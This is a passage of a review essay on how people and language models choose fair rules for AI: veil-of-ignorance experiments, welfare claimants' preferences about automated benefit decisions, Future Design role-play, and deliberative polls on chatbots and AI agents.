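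In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, Hörisch (2008) separated caution from concern for others more directly, in an experiment with 167 students in Mannheim. One player, the giver, started with 12 units of money and could pass some to another player, but half of what they gave was lost. Giving 8 units therefore left both players with 4. In one version, participants knew that they were the giver. In the veil version, they decided how much the giver would pass on before learning which of the two players they would be. A third version kept this uncertainty but removed the other player, and nobody received the money for the empty role. This made it a lottery, in which giving away units made sense only as insurance.

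| Average units given away | Knows they are the giver | Behind the veil | Lottery with no other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Men | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Women | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

People gave away about twice as much behind the veil as when they knew they were the giver. But they gave away nearly as much in the lottery, where there was no other player to be fair to. Having another player involved made almost no difference to how much men gave, but women gave 1.3 units more. This suggests that women cared about equality as well as their own safety, though only 40 women took part in the veil version.

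Few people chose the full equality that Rawls's worst-off rule would require: 14 percent did behind the veil, compared with 4 percent in the lottery. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), the published version of the study, concludes that many people want more equal outcomes behind the veil both as insurance and because they care about equality.

### What people's explanations can show

Weidinger and colleagues attribute the prioritarian choices mainly to fairness. After the round, they asked participants why they had chosen their rule. Two annotators, who did not know each participant's group, marked the answers that mentioned fairness, equality or something similar. In study 1, whether participants mentioned such ideas explained 51.2 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Attitudes to risk, measured by questionnaire, explained 6.5 percent, and political orientation explained 1.0 or 2.5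 percent, depending on the scale. The percentages indicate how much knowing each factor improves predictions of people's choices.

This comparison favours fairness, because the remarks explained the choice itself and the questionnaire was a separate measure. Someone who chose the prioritarian principle because they feared getting a sparse field could easily call it the fair option, especially after reading that it helped the disadvantaged, while someone who chose the maximisation principle had less reason to mention fairness. The remarks would then predict the choice well even if fear had caused it. Participants also wrote their explanations after seeing the round's result, and may have adjusted their reasons to fit it.

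One participant, who did not know whether their field would have more or fewer trees, wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone". This could be a moral reason or a precaution, and the participant may not have known which. A more even comparison would also count remarks about risk in the same answers, or use a questionnaire before the game to measure people's concern for fairness.

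In studies 1 to 3, people who mentioned fairness were also more likely to keep their rule when it no longer benefited them. This is some evidence that the remarks were sincere, since someone who only wanted insurance would have no reason to keep the prioritarian principle in a dense field. But it does not show that thinking about fairness caused people to choose the rule or keep it. People who already cared about the worst off would be more likely both to mention fairness and to keep the principle.

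Studies 4 and 5 provide more evidence about why the veil has an effect, because the researchers changed the game itself. In study 4, participants knew that the other three players were bots, so their situation was much like that of the students in Hörisch's lottery. They were still more likely to choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil, although they did not mention fairness significantly more often than the control group. In study 5, the veil led more people to mention fairness but did not significantly change their choices. If the veil worked only by making people think about fairness, the remarks and the choices should have changed together.

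Both studies were small, so the mismatch could be due to chance. People may also treat bots fairly out of habit. Even in study 4, remarks about fairness explained 29.8 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained only 8.9 percent.

An additional group could help separate caution from concern for others. Its members would choose a rule for four other people and receive a fixed bonus regardless of the outcome, so they would have no risk to insure against and no position to protect. If they chose the prioritarian principle as often as people behind the veil, concern for others would be enough to explain the result. If people who knew they were playing with bots also chose it that often, caution would be enough too, and the experiment would not show which motive mattered more when both were present.

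### From four fields to real AI systems

The participants stood to lose at most £1.50 and could see in advance what each rule would do. Gabriel and McKee acknowledge that a rule's effects will not always be this clear. A company that instructs a medical AI assistant to help the worst off first has to decide whether that means the sickest patients, the poorest or those who live furthest from a hospital. Two people behind a veil of ignorance could agree to help the worst off first and still disagree about who the worst off are.

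Nobody in the game owned the assistant, either. People who had paid for it or helped build it might feel entitled to its help even if they had a dense field. Weidinger and colleagues suggest varying ownership and the AI system's capability in later experiments. They also suggest offering a guaranteed minimum and rules that give everyone equal help.

The sample was narrow. The participants lived in the United Kingdom, were fluent in English and had completed at least 200 earlier online studies. Weidinger and colleagues excluded another 16 percent for failing a comprehension test. Their findings about politics may not hold in countries with deeper disagreements about redistribution. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, for example, Polish and North American groups both usually chose a guaranteed minimum, but the Polish groups set it at almost $20,000 a year on average, compared with about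 $11,000 in North America.

In four of the five studies, the researchers also deceived participants by presenting three bots as people in the other fields. This kept the game identical for everyone, but experienced participants may have guessed the truth. Those who did were in the same position as the participants in study 4, and their choices are weak evidence of how they would treat real people. The researchers revealed the deception at the end and paid everyone the full £1.50, so nobody lost money by being generous to a bot.

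Most of the researchers worked for an AI developer, and a company that has to choose rules for its products would benefit from a procedure that makes its choices look impartial. However, the researchers published their data and code, and two of them, Weidinger and Gabriel, acknowledged the limits of such experiments. In an interview with Nautilus, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), they called the work a proof of concept and said that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods.

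No independent team seems to have replicated the harvesting game with human participants yet. Related experiments outside AI offer some support. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) reviews studies that compare decisions made before and after people learn their role. Several found a significant difference, while others found mixed results or no significant difference. Where there was a difference, people tended to be more considerate of others before they knew their role, and the paper's own experiment found the same.

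### Language models behind the veil

Some researchers have put language models behind the veil of ignorance instead of people. Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity* that models are appealing for this purpose because they have no class, family or savings to protect, while their training text includes the views of people in many positions. Neuman calls this a possible "view from everywhere" and proposes testing whether models reason impartially. If they did, and agreed with each other, they might be an inexpensive way to find rules that people would accept.

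But different models make different choices. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a poster from a 2025 workshop, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four models to choose between societies without knowing whether they would be in the high-income or the low-income group. The two groups earned $100,000 and $10,000 in the most unequal society, $60,000 and $30,000 in the next, and $50,000 and $35,000 in the third. In the last, everyone earned $40,000. All four models avoided the most unequal society. One, phi4, consistently chose complete equality, while two others, gemma3 and qwen3, favoured the societies in between.

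A second survey added low, moderate or high social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. phi4 chose the equal society with high mobility in all 100 runs. Everyone in that society earns 40 thousand, so there is no higher income to move up to and mobility should make no difference. The answers probably reflect how favourably people write about social mobility rather than a comparison of what life in each society would be like.

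In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. The agents agreed on a guaranteed minimum in 29 of 33 groups, compared with 23 of 34 human groups. The gap is partly an artefact, because seven of the human groups reached no agreement. These appear to be the Polish groups that, according to Frohlich and Oppenheimer, were mistakenly stopped at their first deadlock. Among groups that did agree, 29 of 30 AI groups and 23 of 27 human groups chose the guaranteed minimum.

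The similarity disappeared when Deck and colleagues changed the models. Fourteen of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income with Chinese models, compared with four with American models and only one human group. When the instructions were in English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on a guaranteed minimum, but only 17 of 34 did when they were in Spanish, and another 15 reached no agreement.

The form of the question can also change the answer. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* that models' choices about distributing resources did not match human preferences. They also found that some models gave very different answers when they could select a distribution from a list instead of proposing one themselves.

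Someone who used a model in place of the public could therefore get a different principle by switching models or translating the question. People disagree too, but a survey can measure how many of them hold each view, and counting how often a model gives each answer cannot.

The veil also has no obvious purpose for a language model, which has no position of its own in the society it is choosing for. When two models give different answers, the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them, or from how the researcher asked. Neuman points out that an answer that sounds impartial may only reflect the views of educated, English-speaking institutions, or training that rewards talk of fairness and inclusion. He would use models to compare arguments and find neglected views, but not to replace consulting the people affected, who must be able to correct a model's descriptions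 of them.

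## Answering from someone else's place: welfare claimants and future generations

Surveys often reach few of the people a policy affects most, and they can't reach people who haven't been born. Researchers can instead use a role-taking question, in which someone answers as a person in a stated position would. If people in that position also answer for themselves, researchers can measure perspective error directly by comparing the two sets of answers.

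Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, made this comparison for AI that decides who receives welfare benefits. Such systems can shorten the wait for a decision, but many focus on detecting fraud and wrongly refuse some people who are entitled to the money. The three studies involved 3,249 claimants and non-claimants in the United States and the United Kingdom.

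### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

The first study took place in February 2022 with 987 Americans, who resembled the population in age, sex and ethnicity. A fifth of them were claiming benefits. Respondents compared a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a claim, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5 to 30 percent more wrongful refusals. For each of the 36 combinations of six speeds and six error rates, they chose a number from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

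The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer as a claimant or as a taxpayer. Those answering as claimants read "You are applying for a social benefit", while the others read that someone else in their city was applying. So some actual claimants and non-claimants answered from their own position, and the rest answered from the other group's.

People who answered from their own position cared about both speed and accuracy. On average, they would accept about 2.4 percent more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide in all 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. The gap averaged 5.9 points and reached almost 13 points when the AI was only a little faster and a little less accurate.

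The second study, in September 2022, had 1,462 participants in the United Kingdom. About half received Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. In this study, the public servant took four weeks, and the AI was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20 percent more wrongful refusals. Anyone answering for the other group earned an extra 3 pence for each answer within 5 points of that group's average, which gave them a reason to predict accurately.

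| Difference on the 100-point scale | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants less willing to accept AI than non-claimants | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 | 0.9 (not significant) |

In the American study, non-claimants who answered as claimants gave almost the same answers as non-claimants who answered as themselves. They overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points, slightly more than the actual 5.9-point gap between the groups. Claimants did little better. When they answered as non-claimants, their answers shifted only about 1 point toward non-claimants' actual answers. The sample included so few claimants that the difference between the two groups' errors could easily be due to chance.

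The British study is better evidence than the American one that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. British claimants predicted almost five points of the 5.7-point gap between the groups, while non-claimants predicted only 1.5. The payment also made the British question clearer. An American non-claimant who read "You are applying" could have imagined applying with their own savings and confidence in dealing with officials. Their answer might correctly describe what they would want as a claimant, even if it poorly predicted what claimants want.

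Dong and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the asymmetry. In laboratory studies, people who have or feel power find it harder to take another person's perspective. Some sociologists also argue that marginalised groups have more opportunity and reason to learn how dominant groups think. A simpler explanation is that most claimants have at some time lived without benefits, so they know both positions. But British non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew claimants or thought they might soon claim themselves did not predict noticeably better than the rest. Only about 370 non-claimants made predictions, so the study could have missed a small advantage from such experience.

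All these differences are small. When the British participants considered an AI that was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, their answers averaged 45.4, with a standard deviation of 28.7. The 5.7-point gap between claimants and non-claimants is about a fifth of that spread. A randomly chosen non-claimant would be more willing than a randomly chosen claimant only about 56 percent of the time. The non-claimants' average error of 4.2 points was within the 5-point margin that earned a payment, although individual guesses were often further off. Differences of this size matter most when opinion is almost evenly divided, because one group may then lean towards the AI and the other against it.

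The first two studies also predate ChatGPT, and both groups may now feel differently about AI. An explicit right to appeal to a public servant did not detectably change British participants' preferences, although they believed the right existed.

### What claimants care about

The third study, in December 2024, was a conjoint experiment. In this method, people choose between options that differ in several features, and researchers estimate how much each feature matters. Eight hundred Americans, half of them claimants, each chose between 30 pairs of AI programs. They read that public servants took 40 working days to process a claim and wrongly refused 30 percent of claims. The programs cut the wait by up to half and raised the number of wrongful refusals by up to half, so the least accurate programs wrongly refused 45 percent. Both options were always AI programs, so the study measured what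 people wanted from such a program but not whether they wanted one at all.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much a shorter wait or more wrongful refusals changed a program's chance of being chosen, averaged over the five levels of each feature. The figures for people answering as the other group are calculated from the average errors that Dong and colleagues report.

| Who chose | Shorter wait | More wrongful refusals |
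|---|---|---|
| Claimants, as themselves | +6 | −36 |
| Non-claimants, as claimants | +14 | −41 |
| Non-claimants, as themselves | +12 | −39 |
| Claimants, as non-claimants | +11 | −31 |

Claimants cared half as much about speed as non-claimants did. But when non-claimants answered as claimants, they gave speed slightly more weight than when they answered for themselves, which took them further from claimants' own answers. They may have reasoned that someone short of money needs a decision quickly.

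Claimants also gave slightly less weight to wrongful refusals than non-claimants did, which is surprising because they are the ones who would lose the money. Careless answers would make speed and accuracy look less important by about the same proportion, but claimants' weight on speed was about 50 percent lower and their weight on accuracy only 9 percent lower. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants do not recognise. For example, they might want to be able to explain their circumstances to a person. A survey limited to speed and accuracy can't detect such concerns, however well its respondents imagine being claimants.

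The conjoint study provides less support for the asymmetry than the British one. Non-claimants misjudged how much claimants cared about speed and about accuracy, while claimants misjudged only how much non-claimants cared about accuracy. But the claimants' error was 8.0 points, almost as large as the non-claimants' 8.2-point error about speed.

### Why a veil of ignorance does not correct this error

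A veil of ignorance changes how much weight people give each social position, but not their beliefs about what life in that position is like. Giving more weight to the worst off can make perspective error more harmful. Suppose an American non-claimant estimates how willing the whole population is to accept AI decisions, counting everyone equally. Claimants make up a fifth of the population in the study, so overestimating their willingness by 6.4 points raises the overall estimate by only about 1.3 points. If the same person counts only claimants, because they are the worst off, the estimate is 6.4 points too high. Someone who sincerely wants to help claimants can therefore choose a worse policy for them than someone who treats everyone alike.

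Research on illness and disability shows that people can also misjudge how good life is in another position. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) repeatedly asked dialysis patients and healthy people about their mood during daily life. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox*. Just over half of those with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outside observers often assume that such lives are undesirable.

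Riis and colleagues attribute part of the error to people not foreseeing that they would adapt. A healthy person imagining dialysis probably thinks of the needles and lost afternoons, but not of the friendships and routines that would continue as before. Someone imagining losing their job to AI may similarly picture the first month of unemployment but not the fifth year.

Healthy people were too pessimistic about life on dialysis, but non-claimants were too optimistic about claimants' willingness to accept AI, so an outsider can't correct for this by always assuming that other people's lives are better than they seem. Reported happiness isn't enough to decide policy either. A patient may be as cheerful as anyone else and still be willing to give up a great deal to be healthy again, and people who have had to lower their expectations may report being satisfied with very little. Researchers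 therefore have to ask people both how their lives are and what they would change about them.

### Speaking for people who are not yet born

Future Design is a Japanese method for including future generations in today's decisions. Some participants become an "imaginary future generation" and speak for people who will live decades from now. The University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices* traces the idea to discussions there in 2012. In 2015, residents of Yahaba used the method to plan their town's future. One group spoke for the people of 2060 and another for the present generation, and the two then negotiated a joint plan.

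Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues tested the method in a bargaining game with 180 Japanese students (*Negotiating with the future*, 2016). Each "generation" was a group of three, and five generations formed a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose option A or B and agree how to share the money. The first group in each chain could take 3,600 yen with A or 2,700 yen with B. Whenever a group chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, while B left them unchanged. If all five groups chose A, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen in turn, or 9,000 yen in total. If they all chose B, they would receive 13,500 yen in total. Each group could still earn more by choosing A, and later groups had no way to reward or punish it.

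In seven of the twelve chains, one randomly chosen member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups. This representative's own payment still depended on what the current group decided.

| | No representative | With a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose B | 7 of 25 (28%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Ordinary members who favoured B at the end | 21 of 75 (28%) | 36 of 67 (54%) |
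| Representatives who favoured B at the end | – | 23 of 33 (70%) |

Each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so the decisions were not independent. But the difference remains when each chain counts as a single observation. In chains without representatives, an average of 1.4 of the five groups chose B, compared with 3.0 in chains with representatives. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time.

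The representatives also seem to have influenced the others, because ordinary members favoured B more often when their group included a representative. The effect came mainly from groups with members who were less inclined to share, as measured by a questionnaire. None of the nine such groups without a representative chose B, but 13 of the 21 with one did. When all three members were inclined to share, 7 of 16 groups without a representative chose B, compared with 8 of 14 with one.

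Kamijo and colleagues warn that the effect they measured may be too large because Japanese students could have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The students could also see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room, which nobody can do in real life.

The game mainly tested own-position weight. The representatives knew that later groups wanted more money, so there was little room for perspective error. Someone who speaks for the people of 2060 has a much harder task because they don't know what those people will value. Dong and colleagues could compare the answers given on behalf of claimants with claimants' own answers, but nobody can do that for people in 2060 yet.

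People can also take on the role without any discussion. For *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in Taiwan online at the end of 2021 and analysed 950 responses. A random half answered five open questions that helped them imagine future generations, then took on the role of one. This increased the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11 percent. Some of the effect may again come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Kuo and colleagues also describe one study in Bangladesh in which the method had a considerable effect in rural areas but little in cities, and another in which it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

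Future Design does not yet seem to have been used to make AI policy. The University of Osaka lists 33 representative uses up to 2026, on subjects from water pipes to drug research, and none concerns rules for AI. The closest is a 2024 workshop in which company employees, local officials and students considered how digital technology could help with disasters, climate change and health by 2050. At a 2023 meeting on energy, participants speaking for future generations proposed that technology should make a three-hour working day possible and that people should spend some of the free time on environmental work.

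A group that used the method for AI would have to decide which future people each participant represents. The people of 2060 will differ in income, job and dependence on the state. A participant told only to speak for "future generations" has to imagine a place among them, and may well choose a comfortable one. In the five-group country, a representative who imagined life in the top group would recommend fast deployment, while one who imagined life in the lowest group would recommend sharing. Organisers could avoid this by giving each representative a specific position, such as that of a person in 2060 who has never had a paid job.

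Participants in Yahaba followed a different procedure in 2017. They considered public buildings and housing first as themselves and then as people of the future. In a third round they could take either view, but had to explain their decision and advise future generations. Having the same people answer in different roles makes it easier to see which opinions depend on the role. Researchers could do the same with AI policy by recording what each person wants before, during and after speaking for someone else.

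### Language models as stand-ins for absent groups

Some researchers want AI itself to speak for people who are missing from a discussion. In *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI*, Maruyama is investigating whether a model with access to scientific evidence could play the future generation, because role-play with human participants is hard to organise on a large scale. Taniguchi and Takenaka (2025) studied a workshop in which young people in the Japanese town of Higashikagura used ChatGPT to discuss the year 2050. They note that a model can speak for absent people without deferring to those present, but may also give false or politically biased information. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) argue that models should simulate discussions to support human judgment, not replace it.

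*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that a model can predict what people want from life. The researchers showed pairs of fictional life stories to Americans and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked which life each would prefer. Each story covered a whole life, including work, family and death, and the stories varied in details such as income and age at death. The researchers analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the adult population. They collected the model's answers before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned those results in training.

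Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same life 61 percent of the time. The model's choice matched a person's about 66 percent of the time when it answered at once and 68 percent when it reasoned first, so it predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

Part of the explanation is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 percent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that if people were consistent, an average of 80 percent would prefer the same life in each pair. The model identified the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and in 92 percent when it reasoned first.

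This makes the model a good predictor of the majority, but an absent group may be in the minority. If welfare claimants were a fifth of the population and always disagreed with everyone else, a model that always identified the majority's choice would be right about 80 percent of people and wrong about every claimant. Real groups agree much more than this, as the small gaps in the welfare studies show, but a model with a high overall score may still predict a particular group poorly.

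Abdel Haq and colleagues tried telling the model whom it should represent. One version gave it each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and another added their answers to eight questions about money, work, risk and similar subjects. Neither version meaningfully improved the model's predictions of people's preferences. The researchers suggest that much of the text used in training reveals little about its writer, so a model may not learn how people's circumstances relate to what they want. It is still unknown whether a better prompt could reveal the preferences of a particular group.

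Earlier models had a similar problem with political and social opinions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that models represented some groups of Americans poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. Newer models may do better, but the null result with GPT-5.4 suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

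Predicting a choice is also easier than predicting how strongly people feel about each part of it. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it was better at predicting which life each person would choose, but its answers valued a longer life, relative to income, at more than twice what people did. When it answered immediately, its valuation was about 44 percent above theirs, a difference that could be due to chance. A government that used the reasoning version to decide how much to spend on health could be badly misled.

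Written sources may contain the same perspective errors that people make. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models could help reveal the preferences of people who left written traces but can't answer a survey. This is more promising for people who wrote about their own lives than for people described mostly by others. If journalists and officials write most of the text about welfare claimants, a model may learn what non-claimants imagine claimants want.

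The welfare studies provide a way to test this. Researchers could ask a model to predict how claimants would rate each combination of speed and wrongful refusals, then compare its average error with the British non-claimants' average error of 4.2 points. They would need a new survey, because the existing results are public and a model may have learned them. They should also ask claimants what matters to them besides speed and accuracy, and check whether the model predicted their answers. Nobody can run such a test for people who will live in 2060, whether a language model or a person speaks for them.

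## What deliberative polls on AI change

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the same people balanced briefing, small-group discussions and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. A participant who answers on behalf of welfare claimants might have met one in their discussion group, rather than having to imagine them as they would in an ordinary survey.

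Deliberation could, in principle, reduce all three errors. A briefing on which jobs AI is likely to affect could correct a placement error, and a conversation with a claimant could correct a perspective error. People who have to justify their opinion to others in different positions may also give their own position less weight. But most published results describe how average opinion changed, which can happen without a reduction in any of these errors.

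### How a deliberative poll works

In October 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave towards users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The polling company YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and asked whether they would like to join online discussions. A third were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people to the discussions and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group.

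Those invited could read background material, checked by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over a weekend, 1,545 of them met by video in small groups. Software developed at Stanford University managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group on to the next proposal. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in plenary sessions. Afterwards, participants and controls completed a second survey. Participants answered individually and never had to reach a joint decision, whereas members of a citizens' assembly write recommendations together.

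The control group shows how opinion would have changed without the event. People may change their minds between the two surveys because of the news, or because the first survey made them think about the subject. If support for a proposal rises from 40 to 55 percent among participants and from 40 to 47 percent among controls, the event accounts for only 8 of the 15 points. Without a control group or an earlier survey, a result is hard to interpret. For example, the British innovation foundation Nesta reports that after a series of workshops on an AI note-taking tool for social workers, 74 percent of participants thought its benefits outweighed its risks, but that figure alone doesn't show how many thought so beforehand.

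The comparison also depends on the two groups being alike. In Meta's forum, 39 percent of those invited took part, while 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusual. Before the event, participants and controls differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil, about what chance would produce across some three dozen proposals. In Germany, however, they differed on 13 of 36. Subtracting the controls' change adjusts for different starting points, but not for any greater willingness among participants to change their minds.

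### Support for AI in Norwegian public services

A Norwegian poll had a more informative control group. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked whether the authorities should use AI to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to release on parole. In June and September 2022, 118 people discussed these questions, while a control group of 89 discussed carbon capture (Arnesen, *Enhancing public sector AI*). Both groups received briefing materials and spent about five hours in discussions and expert sessions, so deliberation itself can't explain a difference between them.

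The supplement to the paper, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

| Use of AI | Discussed AI: before and after | Discussed carbon capture: before and after | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.3, 5.2 | 4.2, 4.3 | +0.9 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.3, 5.2 | 4.0, 4.1 | +0.8 |
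| Parole | 3.6, 4.5 | 3.5, 3.4 | +1.0 |

These effects are large, between half and three-quarters of a standard deviation. Even very bad news about their own occupation moved workers in Golin and Rauh's study by only about a third of a standard deviation. Participants in the deliberative poll went from slightly opposing AI in parole decisions to slightly favouring it.

Participants also said they knew more about AI afterwards, and Arnesen and colleagues link this to their greater support. The experiment shows that the event increased both reported knowledge and support, but not that one caused the other. Knowledge also often varies with social position. fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page about the research project behind the poll, describes a survey of Norwegian citizens, politicians and public administrators. Administrators reported the most knowledge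 of AI and were the most willing to use it to settle refugees, while ordinary citizens reported the least knowledge and were the most sceptical. Administrators may see benefits that others miss, but they would use the system without having to live where it placed people.

A random sample of 118 residents will normally include only a handful of people on long-term sick leave, and even fewer refugees awaiting settlement or prisoners hoping for parole. The rise in support therefore comes almost entirely from people outside the affected groups. In the welfare studies by Dong and colleagues, non-claimants were more willing than claimants to accept AI decisions and overestimated how willing claimants were. The Norwegian poll can't show whether affected people would have become more supportive after the same discussions.

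The sample was also unrepresentative in other ways. The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population registry, and fewer than 1 percent took part. Sixty-one percent of participants had higher education, compared with 37 percent of everyone drawn, though their incomes were typical. According to fAIrgov, a related experiment found that people are more willing to attend such events if the pay is better and they don't have to reveal their opinions publicly. Pay and privacy might both matter to someone who depends on the service under discussion.

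### Who sets the questions

In a November 2025 deliberative poll, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but less so if users had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants preferred this to having agents guess those norms from a user's language or location.

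The other poll took place a month earlier. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. They discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems.

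| Poll | Participants | Who organised or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian public services, 2022 | 118, plus 89 controls | funded by the Research Council of Norway |
| Chatbots, October 2023 | 1,545, plus 1,108 controls | Meta, with Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team |
| AI policies, October 2025 | 202 and 52, plus 273 and 67 controls | Stanford; its page on the poll names no funder |
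| AI agents, November 2025 | 503 | Stanford, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft; neither organiser's summary says who paid |

Company involvement is common. The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* describes a report on similar projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A sponsor can benefit from such a poll without influencing anyone's answers, because the choice of questions limits what people can say. One of the two guiding questions in the agents forum was where users see the most value in agents, and the Meta forum asked how chatbots should engage with users. Both agendas therefore put everybody in the imagined position of a customer. A call-centre worker could be asked how an agent should treat its users, but not whether it should replace call-centre workers.

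The Colorado proposals let participants consider AI from a wider range of social positions. Someone discussing AI in housing could think as a tenant whom an algorithm has rejected or as a landlord who wants reliable tenants. Outside experts can help keep a briefing balanced, as they did for the agents forum, but they would also need to check whose questions are missing from the agenda.

### Average opinion and the gap between groups

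Deliberation can change average opinion without narrowing the gap between people in different social positions. Suppose 30 percent of claims handlers and 70 percent of shareholders support fast deployment before a deliberative poll, and the two groups are equally large. If support rises by 10 points in both groups, the average rises but the gap stays at 40 points. If support instead becomes 45 and 55 percent, the gap shrinks to 10 points and the average stays at 50 percent. The gap also shrinks to 10 points if support becomes 60 and 70 percent, but only the claims handlers' support has changed. They may have learned that their jobs are safer than they thought, or deferred to more confident speakers.

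In the Meta forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 5 points in Brazil, Germany and the United States and by 9 points in Spain. Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots, about 60 percent of participants, with those who had not. Before the event, American users were about 20 points more in favour of humanlike chatbots than non-users, and 20 to 30 points more in favour of letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. These gaps generally narrowed slightly as the two groups moved towards each other, and the same happened in Germany.

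The two exceptions were both about offensive answers. In Spain, the gap between users and non-users widened slightly. In Brazil, users were at first only slightly more supportive than non-users of letting chatbots offend people who know what to expect. Non-users then withdrew their support, and the gap became the largest of any in Brazil. Discussion may have made non-users more aware of a risk that users were already used to.

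Some of the narrowing might have happened without any discussion. The largest gaps in a first survey are partly due to chance, so they tend to be smaller in a second. Some non-users also tried a chatbot between the surveys, as the share of participants who had used one rose by 7 to 12 points. Comparing the same gaps in the control group would help test this, but Chang and colleagues describe them only for participants. Chatbot use is also a weak indicator of someone's income, job or dependence on the state.

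The results by education bear more directly on social position, but they are less encouraging. In Germany and the United States, the gaps between education groups changed little. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 American participants (2.8 percent) and four Spanish participants (1 percent) had no more than primary education. Chang and colleagues report that support for predictable chatbots was 30 to 40 points lower in this Spanish group than among better-educated participants, but each person's answer in a group of four counts for 25 points before weighting. In *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, a conference abstract about the same forum, Arnesen, Tai and Serban say it remains unclear how much such shifts vary between demographic groups.

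### How many people a comparison needs

Estimates from the American poll on AI policies are much less precise for subgroups than for the whole sample. If a fifth of its 202 national participants belong to an affected group, such as tenants whose landlords use screening algorithms, the group has about 40 people. If half of them support a proposal, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true share could plausibly be from 35 to 65 percent. For the whole sample, the margin would be 7 points. A fifth of the Colorado sample is only ten people, so the margin would be about 30 points.

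A change in the gap between two groups is even harder to detect. Suppose three in ten people switch sides between the surveys, half of them in each direction. The gap between the 40 affected people and the other 162 would have to change by about 19 points to be distinguishable from chance. If a fifth of the 273 controls also belong to the affected group, and the researcher subtracts the change in the same gap among the controls, the threshold rises to about 25 points.

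Real differences may be much smaller than this. American claimants and non-claimants differed by 5.9 points on Dong and colleagues' 100-point scale. If answers were as spread out as in their British study, a poll with 40 claimants and 162 non-claimants would have a margin of error of about 10 points on that gap, so it could easily show no gap or one twice as large.

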